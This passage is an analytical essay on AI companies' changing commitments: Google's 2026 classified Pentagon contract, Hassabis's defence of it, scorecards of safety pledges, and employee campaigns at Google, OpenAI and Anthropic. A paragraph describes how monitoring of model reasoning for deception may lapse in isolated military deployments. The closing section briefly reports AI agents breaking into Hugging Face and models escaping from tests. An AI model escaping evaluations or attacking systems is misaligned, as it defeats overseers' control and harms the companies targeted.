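The 2026 contract lets the Pentagon use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose", according to Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026). It does mention weapons. Google and the Pentagon agree that the AI "should not be used for" two things, domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, "without appropriate human oversight and control". This sounds a little like the 2018 principles, but it commits the Pentagon to very little:

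- Lawyers normally write "shall not" when they mean to forbid something, and "should not" when they are giving advice. Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* quotes a lawyer, Charlie Bullock, on why the wording doesn't bind.
- "Domestic" leaves out surveillance of everyone outside the United States, including people in London, where DeepMind has its headquarters.
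- "Appropriate" leaves open who decides how much oversight is enough. The Pentagon's own policy on autonomous weapons already requires "appropriate" human judgement, and it doesn't ban them.
- "Lawful" adds little, because Platformer found essentially no federal laws on military AI and no statute at all on autonomous weapons.

Google also accepted that it has no right to veto the government's lawful operational decisions, and agreed to help adjust the AI's safety settings and filters when the government asks.

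To compare the texts, suppose a military analyst asks Gemini to pick 300 likely targets from drone footage, and an officer approves each one before anybody fires:

| Text | Words that matter | Would it allow this? |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 sale terms | No military or weapons use | No |
| 2018 AI Principles | No technology mainly meant to injure people or "directly facilitate" injury | Probably not |
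| 2018 pledge | No support for weapons that attack "without human intervention" | Yes |
| 2025 AI Principles | Benefits must substantially outweigh risks | If Google thought it worthwhile |
| 2026 contract | "Any lawful government purpose" | Yes, and Google might never know |

The officer's approval may be a very weak safeguard against errors. If she has an hour to check all 300 targets, she can spend 12 seconds on each. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that an operator with hundreds of AI-selected targets and little time can hardly review them for errors, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*. The article also says that nobody has shown that Google's models select targets by themselves.

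### How Hassabis defends the change

When Perrigo asked Hassabis in April 2025 whether he had compromised in order to build advanced AI, Hassabis said no. He argued that DeepMind needed to work with governments because the world had become much more dangerous and nobody could assume that democratic values would win. He added that working with governments also helps DeepMind work with regulated industries such as banking and health care.

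Hassabis also pointed out that anyone can now download fairly good AI models and use them for anything, so he regarded much of the technology as a commodity. For custom work, he wanted DeepMind to concentrate on areas where it is the best in the world, such as cyber defence and biosecurity, and he thought it had "a moral duty" to help there.

He denied that Google's principles had changed. In his view, they had always required benefits to substantially outweigh harms, and they still required respect for international law and human rights.

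Hassabis is partly right, because the 2018 list did include a test of that kind for technologies likely to cause harm overall. But its separate entries on weapons and surveillance had no such test. Google had promised not to build weapons for injuring people even if it thought the benefits outweighed the harm, and in 2025 it dropped that promise. Alex Turner, a safety researcher who resigned from DeepMind in June 2026 over the Pentagon contract, says people commit to a principle in advance so that they can't talk themselves out of it later, but a promise to weigh each case as it comes doesn't prevent them from doing so.

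Hassabis would have a stronger case if he said that the principles had changed for a good reason. Ukraine has needed weapons to defend itself against Russia since 2022, and a Ukrainian might well not admire Google's old refusal to help with weapons. Turner replies that someone can accept all this and still reject the Pentagon's terms. Google could have offered its AI for missile defence while insisting on human control over each attack on people. The cyber defence and biosecurity work that Hassabis called a duty is also far narrower than "any lawful government purpose".

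Hassabis gave that interview a year before the contract. The Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026) reports that Google defended the contract by saying it was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" of companies supporting national security. Google also told staff that the terms were standard for the industry. That was largely true by then, since OpenAI and xAI had signed similar deals and only Anthropic had refused. But the terms aren't good just because they are standard, and Google helped set that standard by signing.

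The argument that armies can get AI elsewhere has the same strengths and weaknesses as an engineer's claim that somebody else would do her job. The Pentagon would probably have found another supplier if Google had refused. Turner accepts that xAI would have handed over its models anyway, but he thinks Google joining Anthropic in refusing might have encouraged other companies to resist.

### A seat at the table

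Hassabis also came to doubt that contracts and boards could give him what he had wanted from the independence talks. He told his biographer that he had first looked for a "trustless" arrangement that would keep AI safe without anyone relying on Google's goodwill. He concluded that a governance board probably wouldn't do the right thing in a crisis, and that people who write a charter years in advance will probably draw the lines in the wrong places. He described this change of mind as growing up, and set out instead to earn the trust of Google's leaders so that he could take part in safety decisions when they came up.

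Recent history partly supports him. OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but couldn't keep him out. DeepMind's founders set a clear limit in 2014, and it didn't last either.

Turner points out in Transformer that Hassabis had a seat at the table for every one of these contracts, yet the Pentagon deal contains no binding concession to the employees who objected. Turner grants that Hassabis may have prevented something worse. But he thinks that a person in that position faces the same pressures as a board, and also has shares in the company, friends there and a self-image tied to its success. Outsiders also see less of what such a person does than of what a board does.

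Andreas Kirsch, another DeepMind research scientist, reached the same conclusion in his essay "Trust is not Governance". He had already dismissed the contract's restrictions as "meaningless weasel words". According to IBTimes UK, he later resigned too and told the BBC that Google seemed to have limited ability to see how the Pentagon used its AI and no veto over that use. This is a serious problem for Hassabis's approach, because he can object only to uses he hears about.

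A written promise can also be useful when a company breaks it, because the public can find out. Journalists noticed within days that Google had deleted its list. If Hassabis lost an argument with Pichai in a private meeting, the public would probably never know.

The influence that Hassabis describes also depends on him personally. In August 2026 he handed over daily management of DeepMind and became its chairman. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took over and reports to Pichai, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Kavukcuoglu didn't get the title of chief executive. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) cites three engineers who said power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in California. Google disputed this and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and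 research autonomy. Hassabis may still have a great deal of influence as chairman, but he can't simply hand Kavukcuoglu the trust he spent twelve years earning.

### The contest Google left

The best evidence for Hassabis's approach is Google's withdrawal from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms. Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* reports that Google withdrew in February 2026 after an internal ethics review. Its entry had been among the successful ones. Google had dropped its list of forbidden applications a year earlier, so a review without fixed rules can evidently still lead the company to turn down well-paid military work.

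But the reviewers of the drone contest knew what the Pentagon wanted to build. Under the classified contract, Google supplies a general-purpose model and the Pentagon decides later, in secret, how to use it. Google told the BBC that it reviews its government contracts, but reviewers can't weigh the benefits and harms of a use nobody has described to them.

Google's official explanation for leaving the contest was a lack of "resourcing", according to records that Bloomberg saw. Giving that reason may have avoided a quarrel with the Pentagon, but it also meant Google's staff and its rivals couldn't cite the decision as a precedent.

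The secrecy also makes it hard to say whether people who signed the 2018 pledge are keeping it. They can argue that failing to forbid autonomous weapons in a contract isn't the same as supporting them. Turner thinks people can't escape responsibility by agreeing not to look. A fair conclusion is that nobody has shown that the signatories at Google broke their word, but their company has given up the means of finding out. Turner says the signatories should publicly explain how staying is consistent with the pledge, admit that they no longer hold to it, or leave.

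Dean left in August to start a company, which Google will invest in. He told The New York Times that leaving would give him more freedom to pursue scientific discoveries. A reader of Turner's essay *Why I Left Google DeepMind* thought Dean was keeping his pledge by leaving, but there is little evidence for this in his stated reason or in Google's continued involvement.

### Promises about safety

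Google DeepMind makes separate promises in its Frontier Safety Framework, first published in 2024. It promises to test its models for "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could do severe harm without extra safeguards, and to plan safeguards for models that reach them. Google can rewrite this framework, as it rewrote the AI Principles. But California law now requires large developers to follow the safety plans they publish, and no comparable law covers Google's promises about weapons.

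The company hasn't always reported on its models promptly. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but didn't publish the safety report until weeks later, and an AI governance expert called the report "meager", according to Fortune. Google had described the early version as experimental, but the public was already using it. Google did better that November, when it published Gemini 3 Pro's model card, a summary of the model's abilities and risks, on launch day.

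Rohin Shah, who leads the company's work on the safety of advanced AI, shares some of Hassabis's doubts about written promises. In a December 2025 interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin, he argued that people who worry about AI should stop seeking commitments from companies and build expert oversight instead. Hassabis also seems to think trust inside one company isn't enough. In July 2026 he called for a standards body within the US government to oversee frontier labs, modelled on the one that regulates American stockbrokers, according to *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*.

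The Pentagon contract could also weaken DeepMind's safety work. DeepMind's framework discusses monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs of deception. Turner expects the military to run Gemini on isolated computers that send nothing back to Google, and he doubts the military will have anyone there trained to read the reasoning. If he is right, Gemini could be supervised least on the networks where the military plans missions and chooses targets.

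## Whether changed commitments show drift or learning

Companies that drop a promise usually say that they know more now or that the world has changed, and sometimes they are right. A lab that wrote its safety policy in 2023 had to guess how the models of 2026 would behave, and it would be foolish to keep a rule that turned out to be useless. But a company that wants to drop a promise for financial reasons will give the same explanation, and its staff may believe it.

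### What a principle is for

Turner and Hassabis disagree about whether a company should commit in advance to limits on what it will do. Turner thinks a principle has to hold even when breaking it seems worthwhile, because that is when people are tempted to break it. In his view, Google's policy of weighing benefits against risks isn't a principle, because a company can't break a promise to decide when the time comes. Hassabis doubts that anyone can set the right limits years ahead.

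Both men describe real mistakes. Suppose a company will be offered 20 military projects over ten years, of which 5 would do good and 15 would do harm. If it refuses them all, it loses the 5 good ones. If it judges each case, and the prospect of money leads it to approve a third of the harmful ones, it takes on 5 good projects and 5 harmful ones. Refusing everything is then better if a typical harmful project does more damage than a typical good one does good. A company that trusts its own judgement will expect to approve far fewer than a third of the harmful projects, even if money has already distorted that judgement.

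Hassabis's argument is strongest for technical thresholds. The second version of Google DeepMind's safety framework set one danger threshold at AI that would speed up AI research substantially, for example to twice its 2020–2024 rate, and nobody could know whether doubling was the right level. His argument is weaker for weapons, because people in 2018 already knew what weapons do and that democracies sometimes need them.

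A company can also make a firm rule that can still be changed, if it decides in advance who may change it and how. Turner proposed limits on military AI that Google's chief scientist and a large majority of a review body could retire if Congress passed substantial laws on the same uses. Without such a procedure, the people who want to break a promise also get to decide whether it is out of date.

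### Six questions about a broken promise

Outsiders can rarely see why a company changed its mind, but they can ask:

- Could the company have foreseen its reason when it made the promise? If it says that rivals won't do the same, and it already had such rivals, it has learned little.
- Do its revisions all run in one direction? Experience should show that some old rules were too lax as well as that some were too strict.
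- Did the change come just before the promise would have cost something?
- Did the company announce the change and argue for it?
- Did outsiders with no stake in the matter agree?
- Did the company put anything of equal cost in the promise's place?

None of these questions settles the matter alone, and even bad timing can be innocent.

It is fairly easy to check whether a company announced a change. *Silent Revision* (2026) sorts changes to safety frameworks by whether the company disclosed them. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in 2025, it published a list of twelve changes, including the clause that ties its safeguards to its rivals'. The list omitted a new footnote saying that a model adapted or compressed from one below the "High" danger threshold will ordinarily need no extra safety measures. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gave no explanation when it dropped a commitment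 to have outsiders test its safeguards.

A company's failure to explain why it changed a commitment suggests drift, but a good explanation is only weak evidence of learning. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause and explained why at length, but its main reason was one it could have given in 2023.

Agreement from people with no stake in a change is harder to find, because companies don't have to seek it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that when Anthropic revised its policy in May 2025, no outside body had the power to object, demand a justification or impose any consequence. Critics could complain, but Anthropic was free to ignore them.

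### One revision that looks like learning and one that looks like drift

In 2015 OpenAI strongly encouraged its researchers to publish their work, and in 2018 it warned that safety concerns would lead it to publish less. Google promised in 2018 not to build weapons meant to injure people, and dropped that promise in 2025. Both companies loosened a public commitment, but the six questions give quite different answers:

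| Question | OpenAI publishes less (2018) | Google drops its weapons ban (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Was the reason foreseeable? | Partly, since OpenAI had mentioned safety in 2015, but it had nothing very dangerous to hide yet | Mostly, though Russia had not yet launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine |
| Do the revisions run one way? | No, the same document added a promise to stop competing in some circumstances | Yes, each text since 2014 has ruled out less |
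| Was the promise about to cost something? | Not much, as OpenAI sold no products until 2020 | Yes, Google was selling AI to armed forces and signed its Pentagon contract 14 months later |
| Did the company announce and argue for it? | Yes | It announced new principles, but Hassabis then denied that they had changed |
| Did disinterested outsiders agree? | Largely, about the most dangerous details | They are divided |
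| Did something of equal cost replace it? | Yes, on paper | No |

OpenAI's change looks like learning. It gave up some openness and, in the same document, made a promise that could have made it lose the race. The US government later asked AI companies to protect their unreleased models from theft, so even people with no stake in OpenAI's profits wanted some secrecy. But a company can loosen a rule for a good reason and later use the freedom for something else. In 2023, OpenAI gave competition as one of its reasons for withholding the details of GPT-4.

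Google's change looks like drift because the company wrote no new limits on weapons. The war in Ukraine was a reason to reconsider, but a company that had learned from it might have allowed defensive weapons and written new limits for the rest.

### Scoring the White House promises

Individual cases are easy to cherry-pick, so it helps that researchers have scored many companies at once. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary promises from 15 AI companies, and Apple signed a year later. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned these promises into 30 yes-or-no questions. Two of the researchers separately scored every company, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about three quarters of the 480 scores and settled the rest by discussion with their colleagues. The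 average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Eleven companies scored zero for protecting their models from theft, but publishing details of their defences might help thieves. Some other scores are too high. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-made images and sound, many of them because they didn't make any. Every company got the point for reporting what its models can do, which also helps to advertise them. Wang and her colleagues could not tell what the companies would have done without the promises.

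For people who hope to make a lab safer from inside, the low score on empowering trust and safety teams matters more than the averages. The companies had promised to do this, but only Google and Inflection showed that they had, and OpenAI and Anthropic did not earn the point.

### Scoring the Seoul promises

In May 2024 sixteen companies signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and others joined later. They promised to publish safety frameworks that set limits on severe risks. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), they also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks within those limits.

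The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found in February that most of the sixteen had not fully kept the promise. By November, eight of the twenty signatories still had not published a framework.

Published safety policies are easy to count, but the promise that could stop a catastrophe is the promise to halt development. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the evaluator METR, found conditions for halting development in the policies of eight companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that four of the eight, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, have weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally. The same Index lists Anthropic's Seoul framework as "substantially implemented" because Anthropic said so in a survey. A company can therefore receive that listing even after weakening or voiding its pledge to pause.

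Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored what twelve published frameworks commit their companies to do, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic got the highest score, 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could commit to far more by adopting what others have already published.

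Stelling and her colleagues also found that Google DeepMind had made its promises vaguer. The company replaced its figure of twice the 2020–2024 rate with "substantially accelerating from historical rates", and replaced the names of three oversight councils with "appropriate governance function". It also changed a statement that it *would* update its safety arguments after further testing to say that it *may*. Outsiders will find it harder to tell when a vague promise has been broken. But these changes may not have altered what the company's staff do, and a company can have better safeguards than it describes.

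The law may encourage companies to weaken the wording of their commitments. California can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, which gives a cautious lawyer a reason to change "will" to "may".

### Grades from a panel, and a study of four companies

For the 2026 Index, seven experts graded nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June. The institute gave the experts 37 indicators in six areas, and each expert decided how to weight them. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. No company scored higher than D+ for its plans to prevent an AI catastrophe.

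The panel relied mainly on public documents and couldn't check most of what the companies said. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed. It also campaigns on these issues, and one indicator is whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence that the institute organised.

A company's overall grade can also hold steady when it abandons a commitment, because it can lose marks for the broken promise and regain them by publishing more about something else. Anthropic scored 2.64 in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and 2.66 a year later, although in the meantime it had dropped its pledge to pause.

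Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, examined whether anyone inside a company can act on its safety rules, which such grades can easily miss. He read public documents and news reports about Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. He concluded that competition had left their ethics and safety staff highly visible but with little power over decisions, which he calls "ethics suppression".

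The idea is useful, but Frimpong's evidence for it is thin. He interviewed nobody and judged all the documents himself. He chose companies that had already had public controversies, so he was likely to find conflict. He found little visible conflict at Microsoft but still counted it as an example of the risk. Every company he studied had ethics commitments and faced competitive pressure, so he can't show that the commitments achieved anything or that competition weakened them.

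### Better than rivals, or as good as promised

The scores do suggest that Anthropic, whose founders made safety its reason for existing, still does better than most of its rivals:

| Company | White House promises, end of 2024 | Governance in safety framework | AI Safety Index, 2026 (maximum 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 49% | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 83% | 35% | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 77% (Google) | 12% | 2.01 |
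| Meta | 67% | 15% | 1.32 |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | 0.65 |

Companies score higher in all three columns for publishing things, so part of Anthropic's advantage may come from publishing more. A company doesn't need a founding mission to score well. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, got 38% for governance, more than OpenAI. It may have found strict promises easier to make because its models were further from being dangerous.

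An engineer choosing between job offers should compare the companies with one another, since she can't work for an ideal one. But someone who joined Anthropic because of its 2023 pledge relied on what the company said it would do, and a comparison with xAI, which promised less, doesn't address that. Comparing companies also can't reveal a decline they all share, because the most careful company still ranks first if they all weaken their safeguards together.

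Judging companies only by their own promises has a drawback too, because it is hardest on those that promised most. xAI could avoid the charge of betrayal by promising almost nothing, and if critics counted only broken promises, other companies would soon learn to do the same. A broken promise is good evidence about whether to believe a company's next one, but weak evidence about which company is the most dangerous.

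Anthropic's founders also hoped to make other companies safer. Between the 2025 and 2026 editions of the Index, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta each gained between 0.18 and 0.26 points, while xAI lost 0.58. Changes that small mean little, because the institute had added indicators and a new panel member. The changes to pause pledges are more worrying. Other companies copied Anthropic when it published the first safety framework, and one of the institute's reviewers thinks its retreat has now "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Google DeepMind and OpenAI had already begun loosening their frameworks in 2025, but Anthropic's retreat made it easier for them to continue.

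## What pressure from employees has achieved

Staff protests led Google to promise in 2018 not to build weapons. Employees of AI companies have made many demands since then, and have had the most success when the company could agree without giving up much, or when nearly all of them were ready to leave together.

### Google leaves Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out people and vehicles in drone footage. In spring 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to cancel the company's part in it and to promise never to build technology for war. About a dozen resigned. In June, Google said it wouldn't renew the contract, and it published its AI Principles a week later.

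Only about one in twenty Google employees signed, but the company could afford to give way. The contract was reportedly worth about $9 million at first, in a year when Google's parent company took in $137 billion. A long dispute could have driven away researchers whom rivals were eager to hire. But executives hoped for much larger military contracts later, so giving way put that potential revenue at risk.

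The Pentagon continued Maven with other suppliers. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Layoffs and Automated Warfare* reports that the system now runs on Anthropic's AI, and that 20 people can use it to do targeting work that once took 2,000. Pressure from employees kept Google out of weapons work for about seven years, but did very little to keep the Pentagon from having such a system.

### OpenAI's staff bring back their chief executive

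When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, 738 of about 770 employees signed a letter demanding that the directors reinstate him and resign. They wrote that they might otherwise leave for Microsoft, which had promised jobs to all of them.

OpenAI's directors had to take the employees' threat to resign seriously, because the employees would have lost little by carrying it out. The employees also had money at stake, because investors were about to buy their shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. But many employees admired Altman, and the board had given them no convincing reason for firing him, so money may not have been their main motive.

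OpenAI's staff won a more complete victory than any other AI workforce has, and they won it against the board, the only people who could overrule the chief executive. Employees who want to slow their company down would find this hard to repeat, because slowing down might lower the value of their own shares and a rival is unlikely to offer the whole workforce jobs building AI more slowly.

Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an essay by a venture capitalist, attributes the power of AI staff to their scarce skills. An experienced technologist told its author that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. The number has grown since, but a lab that loses such people can't quickly train new ones. The author also admits that executives control the budgets, and that probably no single employee can stop a release. The essay suggests that staff elect a representative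 to the board. An elected director might at least have been able to tell OpenAI's staff why the board fired Altman before they decided whose side to take.

### The right to warn

The thirteen current and former employees who complained about confidentiality agreements in June 2024 had far less leverage. Several had already left their companies, so they couldn't threaten to walk out. They had the public's attention, though, because OpenAI's exit agreements had come to light less than three weeks earlier. AI for Less Suffering, a website that catalogues claims about AI, lists their four demands. They wanted companies to:

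- stop using agreements that forbid people to criticise the company over risks
- give staff a way to report concerns that is verifiably anonymous
- accept criticism of risks made to regulators and the public
- not retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

OpenAI had already released its former employees from their promises not to criticise it, and in October 2024 it published its internal policy on raising concerns. The demand about confidential information was much harder for companies to accept, because it would let an employee decide when to reveal a company's secrets. An employee who judged badly might publish something that helped an attacker. The signatories partly allowed for this risk by asking employees to try other channels first.

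California has since turned parts of the letter into law through SB 53, its frontier AI law, which has applied since January 2026. It requires the largest developers to set up an anonymous reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports a concern. It also forbids developers from punishing certain employees for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a "specific and substantial danger" of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does at least $1 billion of damage.

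This protection applies even if the company has broken no law, which addresses one of the main complaints in the letter. But it covers only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Omar, the alignment researcher, might qualify. Dana, who leads pretraining, might not, although she could know more about what the next model can do. Beth, the recruiter, almost certainly wouldn't. Dana and Beth could still rely on California's general whistleblower law if they reported something illegal.

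SB 53 doesn't protect people who go to a newspaper or post on X, so it wouldn't have protected Coxon. A lawyer might also doubt that his warning was specific enough to qualify, because it described a danger to the world from the whole AI race.

In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect contractors as well as employees nationwide. In September 2026, Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate* said that the House had just begun a seven-week recess and that any AI legislation was unlikely to pass before the new year.

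Former staff can also take a complaint to an official who has power over the company. In 2025 a group of former OpenAI employees asked California's attorney general to stop the company from escaping its non-profit's control. OpenAI needed his approval, as Fortune explained, and charities and labour groups were pressing him too. OpenAI dropped the plan and made concessions, though nobody can say how much the former employees contributed.

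### Turner's bet on one person

In early 2026 Alexander Turner tried to win another fight over military AI at Google and failed. Most of what outsiders know about his campaign comes from his own account, in which he criticises several well-known people who don't give their side. He warns that readers can't verify his claims about private conversations.

Turner began in January, after federal officers killed at least two people and he learned that Google sold cloud services to the officers' department. Google had already ignored a large petition about these sales. Turner also thought the company wouldn't care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, because AI teams depend on a few stars who are hard to replace. He thought ten stars, or perhaps one, might be enough to change Google's mind. He chose Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, who had publicly criticised the immigration agency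 and had signed the 2018 pledge against autonomous weapons.

Dean suggested that Turner email Pichai, Hassabis and the head of Google Cloud, but none of them replied. In late February the Pentagon gave Anthropic its ultimatum, and Turner tried to stop Google from accepting the terms Anthropic was resisting. He posted a message in an internal channel, noted which colleagues reacted with a heart, and privately invited them to sign a petition. Within a day or two, about 250 people had signed it, asking Dean to do everything in his power to stop such a deal.

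Turner also looked for allies outside Google. At a conference in Paris, he asked Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who had campaigned against autonomous weapons for a decade, to support Anthropic publicly. Russell told the audience that his association would probably poll its members on the question. According to Turner, it never did. The association's director gave Turner several reasons, including that Anthropic had already announced it would hold firm.

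In March Dean signed a court brief by staff from competing labs backing Anthropic against the Pentagon. Eighteen people at Google DeepMind signed it, eight of them through Turner. The New York Times reported that the brief worried some Pentagon officials, who remembered Maven and feared that Google might back out again. This is the best evidence that Turner's campaign had any effect, and it suggests that the 2018 protest still made the Pentagon somewhat wary of Google eight years later. But the Pentagon's doubts couldn't stop the deal if Google was willing to reassure it.

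Turner also wanted Dean to have specific demands to make, so he used his holidays to write a 25-page proposal. It would have required human control over each attack and barred the use of Google's AI to profile people who weren't already under investigation. Seven senior employees, two of them from the cloud business, would have reviewed military contracts, delaying none by more than ten days. Executives could have overruled the reviewers, but the company's AI staff would have been told about it in a yearly report. Turner included some clauses that he expected to bargain away.

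He brought the proposal to a lunch with Dean on 17 March and suggested that Dean lead the review body, but Dean didn't take up the idea. On 1 April he sent it to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. One of them referred him to more junior colleagues, who seemed enthusiastic but told him he wouldn't hear back for months.

In late April more than 600 Google employees wrote to Pichai asking him to refuse all classified AI work. Turner signed the letter, though he would have set a different limit. Google signed the Pentagon contract anyway, and Turner found out from a chat group. He resigned in June without another job, and knew of only one other person who had left over the deal, a director of Android security.

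Pressure from staff at other companies didn't achieve much more. More than 600 people at Google and OpenAI signed a separate joint letter against the Pentagon's demands, according to WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter*. Altman admitted that OpenAI had rushed its own Pentagon deal, but he didn't withdraw from it.

Turner had a good reason for relying on one person. He points out that if a plan needs several senior people to threaten to resign together, the company can break up the group by offering its members bonuses of $15 million. If each of five people has a 70% chance of holding firm, the chance that all five will is only 17%, so a plan that needs all of them is much weaker than a plan that needs one. But if any three are enough, the chance of success rises to 84%. A group can therefore be more reliable than one person if it can succeed without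 a few of its members, as OpenAI's staff could in 2023.

Turner's campaign didn't really test his theory. He infers from the weak contract that Dean never threatened to leave. If he is right, the campaign mainly shows how hard it is to persuade someone like Dean to risk his position. Dean had been at Google since it had about 30 employees, and people who are hard to replace often have the strongest ties to the company. Dean may also have argued against the deal in private and lost.

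### More than a thousand signatures

In July, staff at several companies addressed a short letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), to the US government instead of their own employers. Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI organised it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The signatories warn that AI research may soon be automated and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control. They ask the government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing AI, but they don't ask anyone to slow down yet.

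The letter had 1,134 signatories on its first day, according to a copy of the list kept by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, and 1,224 a day later. By 2 August it had 1,324, as Willison recorded. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, reproduces an early count by company, which takes its staff numbers from LinkedIn and is therefore approximate:

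| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signatories | Staff (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |

These are small shares, but senior people signed at a much higher rate than everyone else. Nearly a quarter of the first day's signatories withheld their names, even though Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist had signed. Some may have wanted to avoid attention, and others may have worked for companies whose leaders hadn't signed.

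The letter's careful wording let people with very different views sign it. Dean Ball of OpenAI said he didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent not to plan for one. His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might urgently need an indefinite ban in the near future.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligence for many years, thought the letter was too soft. He objected that "To realize AI's potential" makes AI sound like a good thing that needs a little extra care, when it could wipe people out. He saw little use in promises of better security and oversight against machines that can improve themselves. He would have preferred the letter to say that society may need the option to stop before automated research gets out of control. Even so, he was glad the letter existed and called it progress.

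Thezvi agreed that Soares's sentence was better but thought the word "stop" would have driven many signatories away. If so, the organisers had to choose between a clear warning from fewer people and a vague one from more. A vague letter can still help if it makes further action easier, but politicians could satisfy it by funding some research on monitoring data centres, without slowing anything down.

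OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, which makes it weak evidence that staff can influence their employers. Anthropic had said in June that it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or pause AI (Metz and Ghaffary, *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*). One of thezvi's readers argued that open letters work when they put pressure on management, as in 2023, and doubted that this one would change government policy. Another reader, who sometimes talks to policymakers, found such letters very useful. He wrote that politicians know they don't understand AI well, so a public statement by experts gives them cover to act.

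### Coxon's post and the Hugging Face break-in

After Coxon resigned in September, employees also began to press their own bosses. "Jacob took the group chat public," one Anthropic employee wrote to colleagues, according to The Irish Times. Staff at several labs met in encrypted chats and at private dinners, and some urged top executives to pause development until proper safeguards were ready. Altman told a staff meeting that week that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals.

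It would be easy to give the staff credit for everything that followed, but the break-in at Hugging Face had come first:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June | Anthropic says the world should have the option to slow or pause AI |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the break-in |
| 28 July | Staff publish the pacing letter |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it has paused some training |
| 6 September | Pachocki writes that labs can't responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer |
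| 8 September | Coxon resigns |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for a slower pace, and Altman and Musk agree |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House accord |
| 30 November | Anthropic delays its next big training run |

The break-ins best explain the summer's pauses. PBS reports that OpenAI and Anthropic announced pauses in some evaluations weeks before Coxon's post, when they disclosed that their models had escaped from tests. OpenAI's leaders were also moving towards a slowdown before Coxon resigned, since Pachocki had published his warning two days earlier.

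The break-in probably also explains much of the attention Coxon received. When Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic in February, his post reached about 1 million views in two days, according to Fortune (2026). Coxon's post had more than 170 million views after about a week, according to Understanding AI. Coxon wrote more plainly than Sharma, and his colleagues supported him in public. But between the two resignations, the public had also seen AI agents attack a real company. When asked what had changed, NPR's reporter mentioned those agents first (Pfeiffer and Huo, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns amid AI safety concerns*).

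The staff still mattered, partly because the break-in affected them too. The Irish Times reports that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met afterwards to discuss what to do, and Coxon said that incidents like it had increased his fears. The heads of the leading labs hadn't jointly backed a slower pace in the seven weeks after the disclosure, but three of them did so within four days of Coxon's post. Amodei may have begun his essay before Coxon resigned, but Coxon and the colleagues who agreed with him had made it much harder for executives to stay quiet.

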